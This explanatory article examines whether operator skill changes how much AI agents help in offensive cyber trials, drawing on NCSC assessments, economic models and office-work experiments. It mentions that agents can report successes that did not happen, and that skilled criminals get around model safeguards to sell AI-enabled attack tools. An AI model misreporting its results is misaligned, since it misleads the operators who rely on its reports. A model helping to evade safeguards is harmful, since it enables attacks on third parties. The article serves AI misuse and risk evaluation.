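# Does operator skill change how much AI agents help in offensive cyber trials?

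## What does it mean for an operator's skill to change the help an AI gives?

Uplift is how much access to an artificial intelligence (AI) system changes a person's performance, compared with similar people without access. Researchers who study AI misuse measure uplift in controlled trials. In computer security trials, participants try to break into practice systems, some with an AI system and some without, and researchers compare how often each group succeeds. Such a trial can produce one uplift figure for all participants, but it is harder to determine whether uplift differs between beginners and experts. Beginners may gain most because AI supplies knowledge they lack, or experts may gain most because they can direct the AI and catch its errors.

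The word "uplift" is slightly misleading because the effect can be zero or negative. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running uplift trials in fields including biosecurity and education. They call the term a misnomer, since some trials find that AI does not improve performance.

### Operators, systems and exercises

The operator is the person who uses or directs the AI system during an attack exercise. Many exercises are capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), in which a participant attacks a deliberately vulnerable system to recover a hidden string. Recovering the string proves that the attack worked, so scoring is simple. An attack chain is a longer series of dependent steps that make up a complete simulated intrusion. A participant who gets stuck on an early step may never reach the later ones.

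How much the operator has to do depends on the kind of AI. A chat assistant answers questions while the person carries out every action. An agent runs commands and tools itself, over many steps, towards a goal that a person has set, but its operator still makes decisions such as what to ask for and when to interrupt. A stand-alone agent gets a goal and no further human help, so the operator has very little chance to use any skill. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports a test close to this. The agent solved each of a set of CTFs in under an hour, from prompts without any meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process hung. The result is evidence of what an agent can do when its operator contributes little, but it does not show how much more or less an expert would have gained from the same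 agent.

"Skill" on its own usually means security skill, the ability to carry out offensive security tasks without AI. AI-use skill is the ability to instruct an AI system, judge its output and recover from its errors. A person can have a lot of one and little of the other, and AI-use skill can grow quickly. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people conflate how well participants use AI now with how well they would use it after a few more years. A trial measures present use, but a company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know about later use.

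A moderator is a characteristic on which the size of a treatment effect depends. To ask whether operator skill changes the help an AI gives is to ask whether skill moderates uplift. The statistical term for the answer is the interaction, which measures how much the effect of AI access changes as skill changes. With two skill groups it takes two subtractions:

uplift of a group = its success rate with AI − its success rate without AI

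interaction = uplift of experts − uplift of novices

A negative interaction means that novices gained more from AI access, and a positive one means that experts did. Researchers can randomly assign AI access but not skill, and experts may also be older than novices, more patient with hard problems, or more used to working with AI. An interaction therefore shows that the two groups respond differently, but not that security skill is the reason.

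### Three patterns

The success rates in the following table are invented. In every case, 10 per cent of novices and 60 per cent of experts complete an exercise without AI.

| Case | Novices, without → with AI | Novice uplift | Experts, without → with AI | Expert uplift | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill levelling | 10% → 40% | +30 points | 60% → 70% | +10 points | −20 points |
| Expert amplification | 10% → 20% | +10 points | 60% → 90% | +30 points | +20 points |
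| Equal gains | 10% → 30% | +20 points | 60% → 80% | +20 points | 0 |

In skill levelling, less skilled people gain more from AI than experts do, so the gap between them narrows, in this example from 50 percentage points to 30. In expert amplification, more skilled people gain more and the gap widens to 70 points. With equal gains, both groups improve by the same amount and the gap stays at 50. A trial with as many novices as experts would show the same average uplift, 20 points, in all three cases.

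*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports gains of 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants on the easiest of three attack chains, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant. In general, such differences are hard to measure partly because the groups are small. The median trial that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts had 110 participants. If these were split evenly between novices and experts, with and without AI, each of the four groups would have about 27 people, and one extra success would change a group's success rate by nearly four points.

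People who argue about these patterns are often answering different questions. One question is who performs best with AI. In the table, experts always do, even under skill levelling, where they succeed 70 per cent of the time and novices 40 per cent. But an expert who gets the top score with an AI system may have gained very little from it, and a novice whose success rate has quadrupled may still fail more often than not.

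Measuring who gains most from AI requires the success rates of similar people working without it, so a ranking of AI users alone is not enough. The answer also depends on whether gains are measured in percentage points or as ratios. In the amplification case, experts gain more percentage points, but novices gain more in relative terms because their success rate doubles while that of experts rises by half.

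Then there is the gap between the groups. Measured in percentage points, with AI available to everyone, the change in the gap is the same number as the interaction, as rearranging the subtraction shows:

(expert uplift) − (novice uplift) = (gap with AI) − (gap without AI)

This identity no longer holds if the unit changes or access becomes unequal. In the amplification case, the novices' success rate doubles while the gap grows by 20 points. In the levelling case, if only the experts adopt the AI system, the gap widens to 60 points, although the novices would have gained more from it. Researchers give participants access in a trial, but attackers elsewhere have to find the system, pay for it and get it working.

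### Why the pattern matters for risk

Under skill levelling, AI enables people who previously lacked the knowledge to attack anything to carry out successful attacks. There are many such people, so defenders face more attacks from more directions. Security professionals have long used the term "script kiddie" for an attacker who depends on malicious code written by others. Sperisen and colleagues argue that such attackers no longer need a more skilled programmer, because an agent can write and run the code on demand.

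Expert amplification is AI assistance to a small group of people who are already dangerous. An expert with AI may finish an intrusion in less time, run several at once, or take on a target that was too hard before. A success rate would not show some of these gains, such as when AI cuts an exercise from a day to an hour for an expert who would have completed it anyway.

The number of operators at each skill level affects the risk as much as the size of their gains. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 novices and 100 experts each make one attempt at the rates in the table. Skill levelling then adds 3,000 successes by novices and 10 by experts, while expert amplification adds 1,000 by novices and 30 by experts. Even under expert amplification, most of the additional successes come from novices because there are so many of them. The experts' extra successes would then cause more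 of the added harm only if each did more than about 33 times as much damage as a novice's. That is possible, since experts can attack better-defended and more important targets, but it needs separate evidence about damage.

The same numbers show why an average uplift is a poor guide. In both cases, the average was 20 points in the trial with equal numbers of novices and experts, but across this population it would be close to 30 points under skill levelling and close to 10 under expert amplification. A trial's average depends on the mix of people the researchers recruited, and converting it to another mix requires knowing each group's uplift.

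### The NCSC's assessments by type of attacker

Governments had to judge how much AI would help attackers before trials could measure it. In January 2024 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a forecast for the next two years. It graded the uplift the NCSC expected AI to give three types of attacker in five activities. From lowest to highest, the grades are "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift", so "uplift" alone ranks above "moderate uplift".

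| Activity | Highly capable states | Capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (researching a target) | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Tools (malware, exploits) | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
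| Lateral movement (spreading through a network) | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Exfiltration (taking data out) | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

All three patterns appear in this one forecast. In reconnaissance and social engineering, the least skilled attackers stood to gain most, which is skill levelling. The forecast for lateral movement slightly favours more skilled attackers, and the one for exfiltration shows equal gains. The tools row has no clear order, partly because "realistic possibility", a term from the British intelligence scale of likelihood, doesn't indicate the size of the uplift. If the analysts were right, whether AI helps novices or experts more depends on the stage of the attack, and a trial built around phishing could find the opposite of a trial built around movement inside a network.

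The NCSC expected less-skilled attackers to compromise more devices and accounts. It judged highly capable states best placed to use AI in advanced operations, for example to generate advanced malware. An attacker who gains significant uplift "from a low base" could still be weak.

The document's text and grid differ on malware and exploits. In the text, the NCSC argues that this work, like lateral movement, would continue to rely on human expertise, so any limited uplift would "highly likely be restricted to existing threat actors that are already capable". But the grid shows moderate uplift in tools for novices and only minimal uplift for the middle group. Trade between attackers may explain the difference. The NCSC thought it almost certain that capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay, and a novice who buys a better tool has gained from AI without operating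 it. Trials that test people one at a time cannot detect this kind of uplift.

These grades are expert judgements based partly on classified intelligence, and outsiders cannot check how the NCSC's analysts reached any of them. The three columns also do not separate skill from resources, and none covers well-resourced novices or poorly resourced experts. The NCSC described the top group as well resourced and highly skilled in both AI and cyber operations, and the bottom group as novices with limited resources. It named data, equipment, time and money alongside expertise as conditions for advanced use.

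The next assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, was published in May 2025. It has no grid or grades by type of attacker, but its text keeps much of the earlier ranking. Only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations in the near term, while novices would again gain "from a low base". The assessment also describes more explicitly how novices would gain. Skilled criminals would get around the safeguards on available models and offer AI-enabled tools as a service, which novices would use for opportunistic information gathering and disruption.

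The biggest change in the NCSC's forecast was where it expected AI to help attackers most. In 2024 it had named social engineering, where its own grid showed larger gains for novices. In 2025 it expected the most significant development in vulnerability research and exploit development, which means finding flaws in software and writing code that uses them. It expected gains there at both ends of the skill range. AI-enabled tools would help attackers exploit known flaws in systems whose owners had not installed the fixes, which would raise the volume of attacks. The NCSC linked the prospect of finding flaws that have no fix to skilled attackers who could adapt AI models or build their own.

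In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC also considered fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely by 2027 and wrote that skilled attackers would "need to remain in the loop". The CTF results of Sperisen and colleagues are some evidence against this view, but they do not refute it, because their agent faced passive practice systems with no defender to detect it or respond.

In November 2026 the NCSC published another assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, with projections to 2028. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said at the time that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a previously unimaginable scale, and that AI had not invented new ways to attack. He named China as the state best positioned to use AI against Britain's critical infrastructure, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain must expect AI-powered attack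 on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026).

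## Why might agents help novices more, and why might they help experts more?

An agent is likely to help novices more than experts if the knowledge it supplies matters more than the direction it needs from its operator. If the direction matters more, the agent is likely to help experts more.

### Substitution and direction

In substitution, the AI system supplies skills the operator lacks. To solve a CTF without AI, a person has to recognise what kind of weakness the system may have, know which tools test for it, use them correctly and understand the output. A person who lacks any one of these skills will fail, and a novice usually lacks several. An expert already has most of them, so an AI system that supplies them adds little. A chat assistant supplies them only partly, because the novice still has to carry out its advice and report the results accurately. An agent runs the tools and reads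 the output itself, so it should help novices more than a chat assistant with the same knowledge would.

The operator still has to direct the agent. This means setting the goal, supplying context that the agent lacks, such as which approaches have already failed, and choosing between leads when the agent finds several. The operator also has to check results, because agents can report successes that did not happen, and an operator who accepts a false result will base later work on it. When a run reaches a dead end, the operator has to recognise this, go back to the last sound step and send the agent down another path. Most of this takes security skill as well as skill in using AI. For example, a novice who reads an agent's report that a system has no weakness usually has no grounds for doubting it.

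In a CTF, a novice can tell whether the agent has recovered the hidden string, so an expert's judgement matters only in the steps before that. An attack chain has more intermediate steps at which a run can go wrong unnoticed.

*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) combines both mechanisms in one model. A worker keeps improving a piece of work until they fail to spot another opportunity. Someone who spots the next opportunity 80 per cent of the time makes four improvements on average, while someone who spots it half the time makes one. A better tool raises the value of each improvement, and someone half as skilled at carrying improvements out gets twice the boost. But people who are better at spotting opportunities get that boost more often. If people's skill at carrying out improvements varies enough relative to their skill at spotting them, inequality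 between them first falls and then rises as the tool improves.

Attack chains can make direction even more valuable, because the steps depend on one another. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies work in which the qualities of the separate tasks multiply, and finds that automating some tasks can raise the value of the bottleneck tasks that remain. In a hypothetical chain of four steps, suppose novices succeed at each step 10 per cent of the time and experts 60 per cent. Without AI, almost no novices and 13 per cent of experts complete the chain. If an agent carries out three of the steps with 95 per cent reliability each, completion rises to 9 per cent for novices and 51 per cent for experts, so experts gain far more. If the agent becomes equally reliable at the fourth step, both groups reach 81 per cent, and novices gain more.

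### When the AI can work alone

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, predict that who benefits from AI depends on whether it can work alone. In their model, each person's knowledge is the share of problems they can solve unaided, from 0 to 1. Less knowledgeable people become workers, who attempt problems, and more knowledgeable people become solvers, who help with the problems workers can't solve. Each request for help takes a fraction *h* of a solver's time. The model represents AI as a large number of identical agents that can each solve a share *z* of problems. Autonomous AI can do either job, while non-autonomous AI can only give advice, as a chat assistant does.

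Non-autonomous AI benefits the least knowledgeable people most because it gives them cheap help without competing with them for work. The most knowledgeable may gain or lose, since the AI can compete with them as an adviser.

With autonomous AI the main winners are the most knowledgeable, because they can put agents to work. An agent asks for help only with the problems it cannot solve, so one expert has time to supervise

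number of agents = 1 / (*h* × (1 − *z*))

In Ide and Talamàs's illustration, where *h* = 0.5, an expert can supervise about 3.5 agents that solve 42.5 per cent of problems, or about 13 that solve 85 per cent. Better agents need help less often, so the expert can apply their knowledge to more problems. The least knowledgeable people gain from autonomous AI only if it is good enough, because a weak version competes with them for routine work and draws the best human helpers away from them.

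Offensive cyber trials may not find that chat assistants help novices more and agents help experts more, because several of the assumptions behind that result fit an attack exercise badly.

| Assumption | Its role in the model | Fit with an attack exercise |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome is a market wage | Some people lose because AI does their work more cheaply | Poor: nobody in a trial competes with the agent for pay |
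| One expert can supervise many agents | This is how experts gain so much from autonomous AI | Poor if each person attacks one system, better if the trial counts systems attacked |
| Knowledge is a single, visible scale | An expert can solve everything that a novice can, and firms know whom to ask | Partial: security has specialisms, and an agent may fail where a novice would not |
| Agents ask for help when they are stuck | Experts spend time only on real failures | Doubtful: an agent can report a false success |
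| Computing power is plentiful | Human time is the bottleneck | Good if researchers pay for ample use, poor under a tight budget |
| AI knows less than the best human | Experts still have something to add | Varies: the agent tested by Sperisen and colleagues solved every CTF in its set |

The last assumption matters a great deal, since the most knowledgeable people lose from autonomous AI once it can solve every problem.

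The argument about scale carries over best. An expert who can apply their judgement across many agents gains more than one who works with a single agent. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that one person who is very good at checking results could steer a large fleet of agents. A criminal group could organise itself this way, but a trial that gives each participant one agent and one target would not measure the gain.

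### Knowing one's own ability

Even with a single agent, an operator has to decide when to trust it. That decision depends partly on how good operators think they are, which can differ from how good they actually are. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) measured the two separately in *The ABC’s of Who Benefits from Working with AI*. They asked 732 people to judge whether the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21, and to give a probability. Ability was the share of judgements on the correct side of 50 per cent. Calibration was how close a person's average confidence was to their accuracy, so someone who is 75 per cent confident on average and right 75 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated.

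A randomly chosen group also saw an AI system's probability for half of the photographs. This raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5 per cent. People one standard deviation higher in ability gained about 2 points less than others with equal calibration, and people one standard deviation better calibrated gained about 1.4 points more than others with equal ability. People with low ability who knew it was low gained the most, nearly 10 points.

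Poor calibration reduces the benefit of AI because overconfident people override it when it is right and underconfident people follow it when it is wrong. Low-ability participants tended to be worse calibrated, so many of them gained less than they could have. AI narrowed the performance gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles by 34 per cent, and Caplin and colleagues estimate that perfect calibration would have narrowed it by 61 per cent.

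*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) offers some support for this among trained professionals. It analysed 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. Those who were less accurate without AI tended to gain more from it, and this association became stronger once the analysis controlled for calibration.

In attack exercises, then, a novice can have one useful part of AI-use skill without any security skill. Novices who know they are novices will leave a working agent alone, while an overconfident expert may not. But the effect is unlikely to be the same size as in the photograph task. Judging an age from a photograph is a single step that needs no training, and the AI gave a well-calibrated probability each time. The researchers also told participants that the AI was better than the average person and worse than the best. An operator in an attack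 exercise rarely has such a guide to an agent's reliability, and has to decide whether to trust it many times in one run. CTFs and the photograph task both have clear right answers, but only CTFs give feedback along the way.

### A model of rescue

A small model shows how substitution and direction combine. Let *a* be the chance that the agent succeeds alone, *r* the chance that the operator rescues a run that would otherwise fail, and *p* the operator's success rate without AI. Then

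success with the agent = *a* + (1 − *a*)*r*

uplift = *a* + (1 − *a*)*r* − *p*

The variable *a* represents substitution and is the same for every operator, while *r* represents direction and depends on the operator. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Case | *a* | Novice *p*, *r* | Expert *p*, *r* | Novice uplift | Expert uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 0.30 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.285 | 0.12 |
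| Hard task, weak agent | 0.05 | 0, 0.02 | 0.10, 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Hard task, strong agent | 0.95 | 0, 0.02 | 0.10, 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

On the easy task, a failed run leaves the operator nothing to build on. They start over alone and succeed as often as they would have without AI, so *r* equals *p* and the uplift simplifies to *a*(1 − *p*). The agent helps only when the operator would have failed without it, which happens more often with novices.

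On the hard task, a weak agent helps experts more than novices. Experts rarely finish the task alone, perhaps because it takes too long, but they can finish half of the agent's failed runs by correcting a mistake or building on partial work. Novices can see that a run has failed but can do almost nothing about it. With a strong agent, only one run in twenty fails. Experts still succeed slightly more often than novices, but they gain less from the agent because they succeeded more often without it.

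Subtracting the novices' uplift from the experts' gives the condition for expert amplification, with E for experts and N for novices:

(1 − *a*)(*r*<sub>E</sub> − *r*<sub>N</sub>) > *p*<sub>E</sub> − *p*<sub>N</sub>

The agent widens the gap between experts and novices when the experts' advantage at rescuing runs, multiplied by how often a run needs rescuing, is larger than their advantage without AI. On the hard task, the experts' advantage is 0.48 at rescue and 0.10 without AI, so the agent widens the gap until its own success rate passes about 79 per cent, and narrows it above that.

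If *r* stays fixed, increasing *a* can reverse the pattern only once. But better agents also leave more useful partial work when they fail, which raises *r* for people able to use it, and then the pattern can reverse twice on a single task. On the easy task, novices gain 28.5 points and experts 12. If a new agent fails just as often but gets far enough for experts to rescue 95 per cent of its failed runs, expert uplift rises to 36.5 points while novice uplift stays at 28.5. If a later agent succeeds alone 90 per cent of the time and the rescue rates stay the same, novices gain 85.5 points and experts 39.5. The pattern has changed from levelling to amplification and back again. Two trials with the same task and similar people could therefore correctly find opposite patterns if they used different agents.

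In the rescue model, the gap between novices and experts narrows again because of the scoring, as no one can succeed more than 100 per cent of the time. The model of Agrawal and colleagues has no such ceiling, and it ends in rising inequality because people with good judgement keep finding further opportunities. A pass-or-fail exercise has a ceiling like the rescue model's. An attacker who can always choose another target is closer to the workers in Agrawal and colleagues' model.

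Experts can also gain more without building on the agent's work, if they are better at detecting its errors. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a version of the formula in which the operator must detect the agent's error and then redo the task from scratch. Here *r* is the chance of detection multiplied by *p*, so it cannot exceed *p*. If everyone detects errors equally well, novices always gain more. But suppose that novices succeed 30 per cent of the time without AI, experts 60 per cent and the agent 30 per cent, and that experts detect every error and novices none. Novices who hand over the task then gain nothing, while experts gain 12 percentage points. Huang and colleagues call this kind of result "verification amplification".

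### What the model leaves out

In the rescue model, operators never spoil a run that would have succeeded. In practice, they may interrupt the agent too early, reject a correct result or insist on a worse path. If experts spoiled one in ten of the strong agent's good runs on the hard task, their success rate would fall from 97.5 to 88 per cent, below that of novices who left the agent alone. Caplin and colleagues found evidence of such losses in a simpler setting, where 68 per cent of the people with AI assistance were less accurate than they would have been if they had always followed the AI.

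Operators can also delegate too much work to an agent. Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with data on one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. The clinician was fully correct on 17 cases alone and on 15 with AI, while the AI alone was correct on 14. Working with AI took about a third less time. A difference of two cases is far too small to show that AI harmed this clinician, but people may plausibly accept a few more failures to save effort, even when they understand the risk. A trial participant on a flat fee has more reason to do so than a criminal who is paid only for a successful intrusion.

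Time limits affect rescue too. Checking a long run takes time, and so does correcting it. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) treats these as two separate burdens on the experts who oversee AI-assisted work. In an exercise with a deadline, an expert may find the error too late to fix it, which lowers *r*. Like any success rate, the model also does not count the time that the agent saves.

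Novices can partly make up for a lack of skill by spending money on more runs. A novice who cannot rescue a failed run can start another, and the hidden string in a CTF shows when one has worked. If the weak agent's runs on the hard task were independent, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, 15 runs would give a novice about the same chance as an expert working with a single run. But runs of the same agent often fail for the same reason. In that case, the novice would need many more runs to match the expert, or could not do so with any number.

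## What did experiments in support, writing and consulting work find?

In most of the well-known experiments on office work, including those with support workers, writers and consultants, less skilled people gained more from AI than their stronger colleagues did. In a trial with small-business owners in Kenya, however, weaker performers did worse with AI, and stronger ones may have done better. These studies all tested chat assistants from between 2020 and 2023, so they don't show what happens when an AI system does the work itself.

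### Skill levelling on set tasks

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a business software company. An AI system built on OpenAI's GPT-3 suggested replies during customer chats, which the workers could send, edit or ignore. The company introduced the system in stages, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with those who didn't yet. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because the workers who got the system first may have differed from the rest in other ways.

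With the system, workers resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour on average. They finished chats faster, handled more of them per hour and resolved a slightly larger share. The researchers measured skill by workers' performance before they got the system, and experience by their time in the job. Less skilled and less experienced workers resolved 30 per cent more issues per hour with it than without it. Workers with two months' experience who used the system did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't. The best workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell slightly. People still quote the figures from a 2023 working paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which were 14 per cent on average and 34 per cent for novices.

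The best workers gained so little that this is skill levelling whether the gains are measured as ratios or as extra issues resolved per hour. This is probably because the system passed on what good workers already did. The bank BNP Paribas Fortis explains in *AI* that the system's developers trained it further on past conversations labelled with outcomes, such as whether the worker resolved the issue and how long it took. Consistent with this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that less skilled workers began to write more like skilled ones, and that workers who followed the suggestions more closely gained more.

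The gains were largest for moderately rare problems. Workers had little practice with these, but the system had enough past examples to learn from. For the rarest problems, the system sometimes made no suggestion.

During outages of the AI system, workers still performed better than they had before it was introduced, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. Access to the AI had apparently raised their own skill, which is a reason to measure skill before people get access.

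Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar pattern in a randomised experiment on writing. In the published version, 453 college-educated professionals did writing tasks from their own occupations, with extra pay for good work. Everyone did the first task without AI, as a measure of ability, and a random half then got access to ChatGPT. ChatGPT cut the average time by 40 per cent and raised quality, as judged by independent evaluators, by 18 per cent. Inequality between workers fell because people who had done badly on the first task gained most. MIT News reported that several participants found the tasks similar to their real work.

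### Consultants and the quality of their work

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) report a randomised experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, first published as a working paper in 2023. The AI system was the version of GPT-4 available in spring 2023. After a first task without AI, consultants either continued without it, got GPT-4, or got GPT-4 with a short introduction to writing prompts.

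About half of the consultants then planned the launch of a new shoe in 18 small tasks, such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked in advance that GPT-4 could produce useful work on such tasks from simple prompts. Consultants with AI completed about 12 per cent more tasks and worked about 25 per cent faster. Graders scored the answers for quality from 1 to 10. The average score was 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4 and 5.9 with GPT-4 and the introduction, an overall rise of roughly 32 per cent with AI.

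Dell'Acqua and colleagues split the AI users into a top and a bottom half by their scores on the first task. Both halves improved on the next task, and the bottom half improved more. This is weaker evidence that AI narrows skill gaps than it may seem, because the study tracked AI users from one task to the next and didn't compare each half with similarly skilled consultants who had no AI. People who do badly on one task tend to do better on the next even without help, through regression to the mean. The first score was also only weakly related to later performance, with each extra point associated with only about 0.17 extra points on the shoe tasks.

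AI also did not make the consultants' scores more alike overall. Their standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 0.45 without AI, 0.61 with GPT-4, and 0.52 with GPT-4 and the introduction. Levelling could still have occurred, because it concerns only the gap between people who were strong beforehand and those who were weak. AI can narrow that gap while creating new differences, for example between people who use it well and those who use it badly.

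Other studies also suggest that the best performers gain little from AI and can do worse with it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Choi and Schwarcz, who found that AI helped the weakest law students a great deal in exams, while the strongest did worse with it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that AI disrupted the workflow of top performers. Overall, AI shortened chats and raised customers' ratings, but it did not reduce how often customers came back within three days, so it apparently did not resolve more of their problems.

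Newer AI systems have also improved professional work on average. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes a trial of two systems on legal tasks: o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources. Both improved the quality of work on most tasks, but average gains like these could occur under any of the three skill patterns.

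### Errors that users did not notice

The other half of the consultants in Dell'Acqua and colleagues' experiment worked on a business case in which they had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4 would give a wrong recommendation if someone pasted in the material. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything the consultants needed, but notes from interviews with company staff held details that changed the answer.

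| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time | Coherence of the argument (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 with introduction | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

AI users were right less often, but they finished sooner and argued more coherently. Their arguments were more coherent even when their recommendations were wrong, so readers could not detect the errors from the quality of the writing. Many of the consultants relied on the AI too much, even though they were well qualified, had a financial incentive to do well and were free to ignore it.

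The short introduction to prompting slightly improved work on the shoe tasks. On the business case, people who received it gave even fewer correct answers, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). AI-use skill includes judging an AI system's output as well as getting good text out of it. The introduction may have taught people to get better text without improving their judgement, or it may have made them more confident in a wrong answer.

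Dell'Acqua and colleagues compared the consultants by skill only on the shoe tasks. Their business case shows that AI can make capable people perform worse, but not whether stronger consultants were better at avoiding the error. The case was also a single task, chosen because GPT-4 failed at it, so it can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur in ordinary work. A newer model might solve it easily.

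### Choosing which advice to follow

The clearest case against skill levelling comes from a randomised trial in Kenya, which Otis, Clarke and colleagues report in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. The trial ran from May to November 2023 with 640 small business owners. Of these, 322 could ask an AI assistant built on GPT-4 for business advice over WhatsApp, and the other 318 were the control group. The researchers surveyed everyone's revenue and profits three times before the assistant became available and four times afterwards. They measured skill by whether a business had performed above or below the median beforehand.

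Otis and colleagues found that the AI assistant had no clear average effect. But it made businesses that had been performing poorly do nearly 10 per cent worse, and it may have made those that had been performing well do over 15 per cent better. The loss is more certain than the gain, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.09 respectively after correction for testing several effects at once. The difference between the two groups also had a corrected p-value of 0.02. This is expert amplification in the sense that the gap widened, but partly because AI made weaker performers worse off.

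The two groups chose different advice to put into practice. They had asked similar questions and received similar advice, so neither explains the difference in their results. The assistant's suggestions varied in quality, and some could do harm. For example, Otis and colleagues contrast generic advice to cut prices with a suggestion that a gaming business rent out new accessories. An owner who cuts prices may just earn less on each sale.

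A simple calculation shows how the same advice can help one person and harm another. Suppose that good suggestions raise profits by 20 per cent and bad ones lower them by 20 per cent, and that an owner picks a good one with probability *q*. The average effect is then

20*q* − 20(1 − *q*) = 40*q* − 20 per cent

In an invented example, an owner who picks good suggestions a quarter of the time loses 10 per cent, and one who picks them seven times in eight gains 15 per cent. If every suggestion were good, both would gain 20 per cent, whatever their judgement. Otis and colleagues argue that earlier experiments left less to the user's judgement because they mostly used well-defined tasks on which the AI's suggestions were either all helpful or all harmful.

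Skill may not explain the difference between the two groups, because past revenue and profit also depend on location, savings and luck. An owner with more cash can try a new product, while one with none may be able to do little except cut prices. The groups could therefore have differed in what they could afford, even if they judged the advice equally well. Familiarity with AI does not seem to explain the result. Otis and colleagues found no clear difference between owners who had already used ChatGPT at least once a week and those who had not, although frequency of use is a crude measure of skill with AI.

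In May 2025, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) disavowed a paper that had seemed to offer much stronger evidence for expert amplification. In the preprint, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (November 2024), Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an MIT doctoral student, claimed that an AI tool had helped a company's best materials scientists most. MIT stated in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists acknowledged in the paper, added that its findings should not be relied on. The paper is therefore not evidence for either pattern, and reviews that still count it overstate the case for expert amplification.

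### How these tasks compare with an intrusion exercise

Three features help explain why the results differ: whether good practice was already in the AI's output, whether the user could see its errors, and whether the user had to choose the problem to work on. The entries in this table are judgements based on each study's design.

| Task | Good practice in the AI's output? | Errors visible? | User chose the problem? | Who gained more |
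|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support chats | Yes, except for the rarest problems | Mostly, since the worker reads each suggestion and the customer replies | No | Less skilled |
| Professional writing | Yes | Mostly, since the user can read the whole text | No | Less skilled |
| Shoe launch | Yes | Partly, though few questions had a single right answer | No | Less skilled, on limited evidence |
| Business case | No | Hardly, since wrong answers were well argued | No | Unknown, and AI users did worse overall |
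| Small businesses in Kenya | Sometimes | Slowly, through sales | Yes | Stronger performers |

Less skilled people gained more where the AI's output was good and someone else had set the problem, while stronger performers gained more where the output was mixed and the user decided what to do. There are too few studies to tell which feature matters most, because the Kenyan trial differs from the support and writing studies in all three, as well as in country, type of work and length. The business case combined bad output with a fixed problem, so it could have helped to separate the features if it had results by skill.

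In a CTF, as in a support chat, someone else sets the problem. The researchers choose the target, and the participant knows what success looks like. If the challenge uses a well-documented type of weakness, the AI is also likely to suggest good practice. In both respects, a CTF resembles the tasks on which less skilled people gained more. An unusual system would be more like the rarest support problems, for which the AI had too few examples to learn from.

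Within an exercise, though, operators still have to choose between leads, much as the Kenyan owners chose between suggestions. The consequences of a bad choice are different. If bad suggestions did no harm in the calculation above, the owner with poor judgement would gain 5 per cent instead of losing 10, and the owner with good judgement would gain 17.5 per cent. If both could also keep trying until they found a good suggestion, both would gain 20 per cent. A CTF without a tight time limit comes close to this, because a failed attempt usually wastes only time. Judgement matters more when time is short, or when a defender might notice a failed attempt.

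Errors are easier to see at some stages of an exercise than at others. The final result of a CTF is clearer than any outcome in the office studies, where even a satisfied customer could come back with the same problem. But an error in the middle of an attack chain can be hard to notice, as in the business case, when a plausible report leaves out the important detail.

An intrusion exercise also mixes kinds of work that AI has affected differently. A 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered more than 100 experiments. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues' summary, people working with AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite the same review as finding that AI helps more with creating content than with making decisions. Operators do both when they write code and then decide where to use it.

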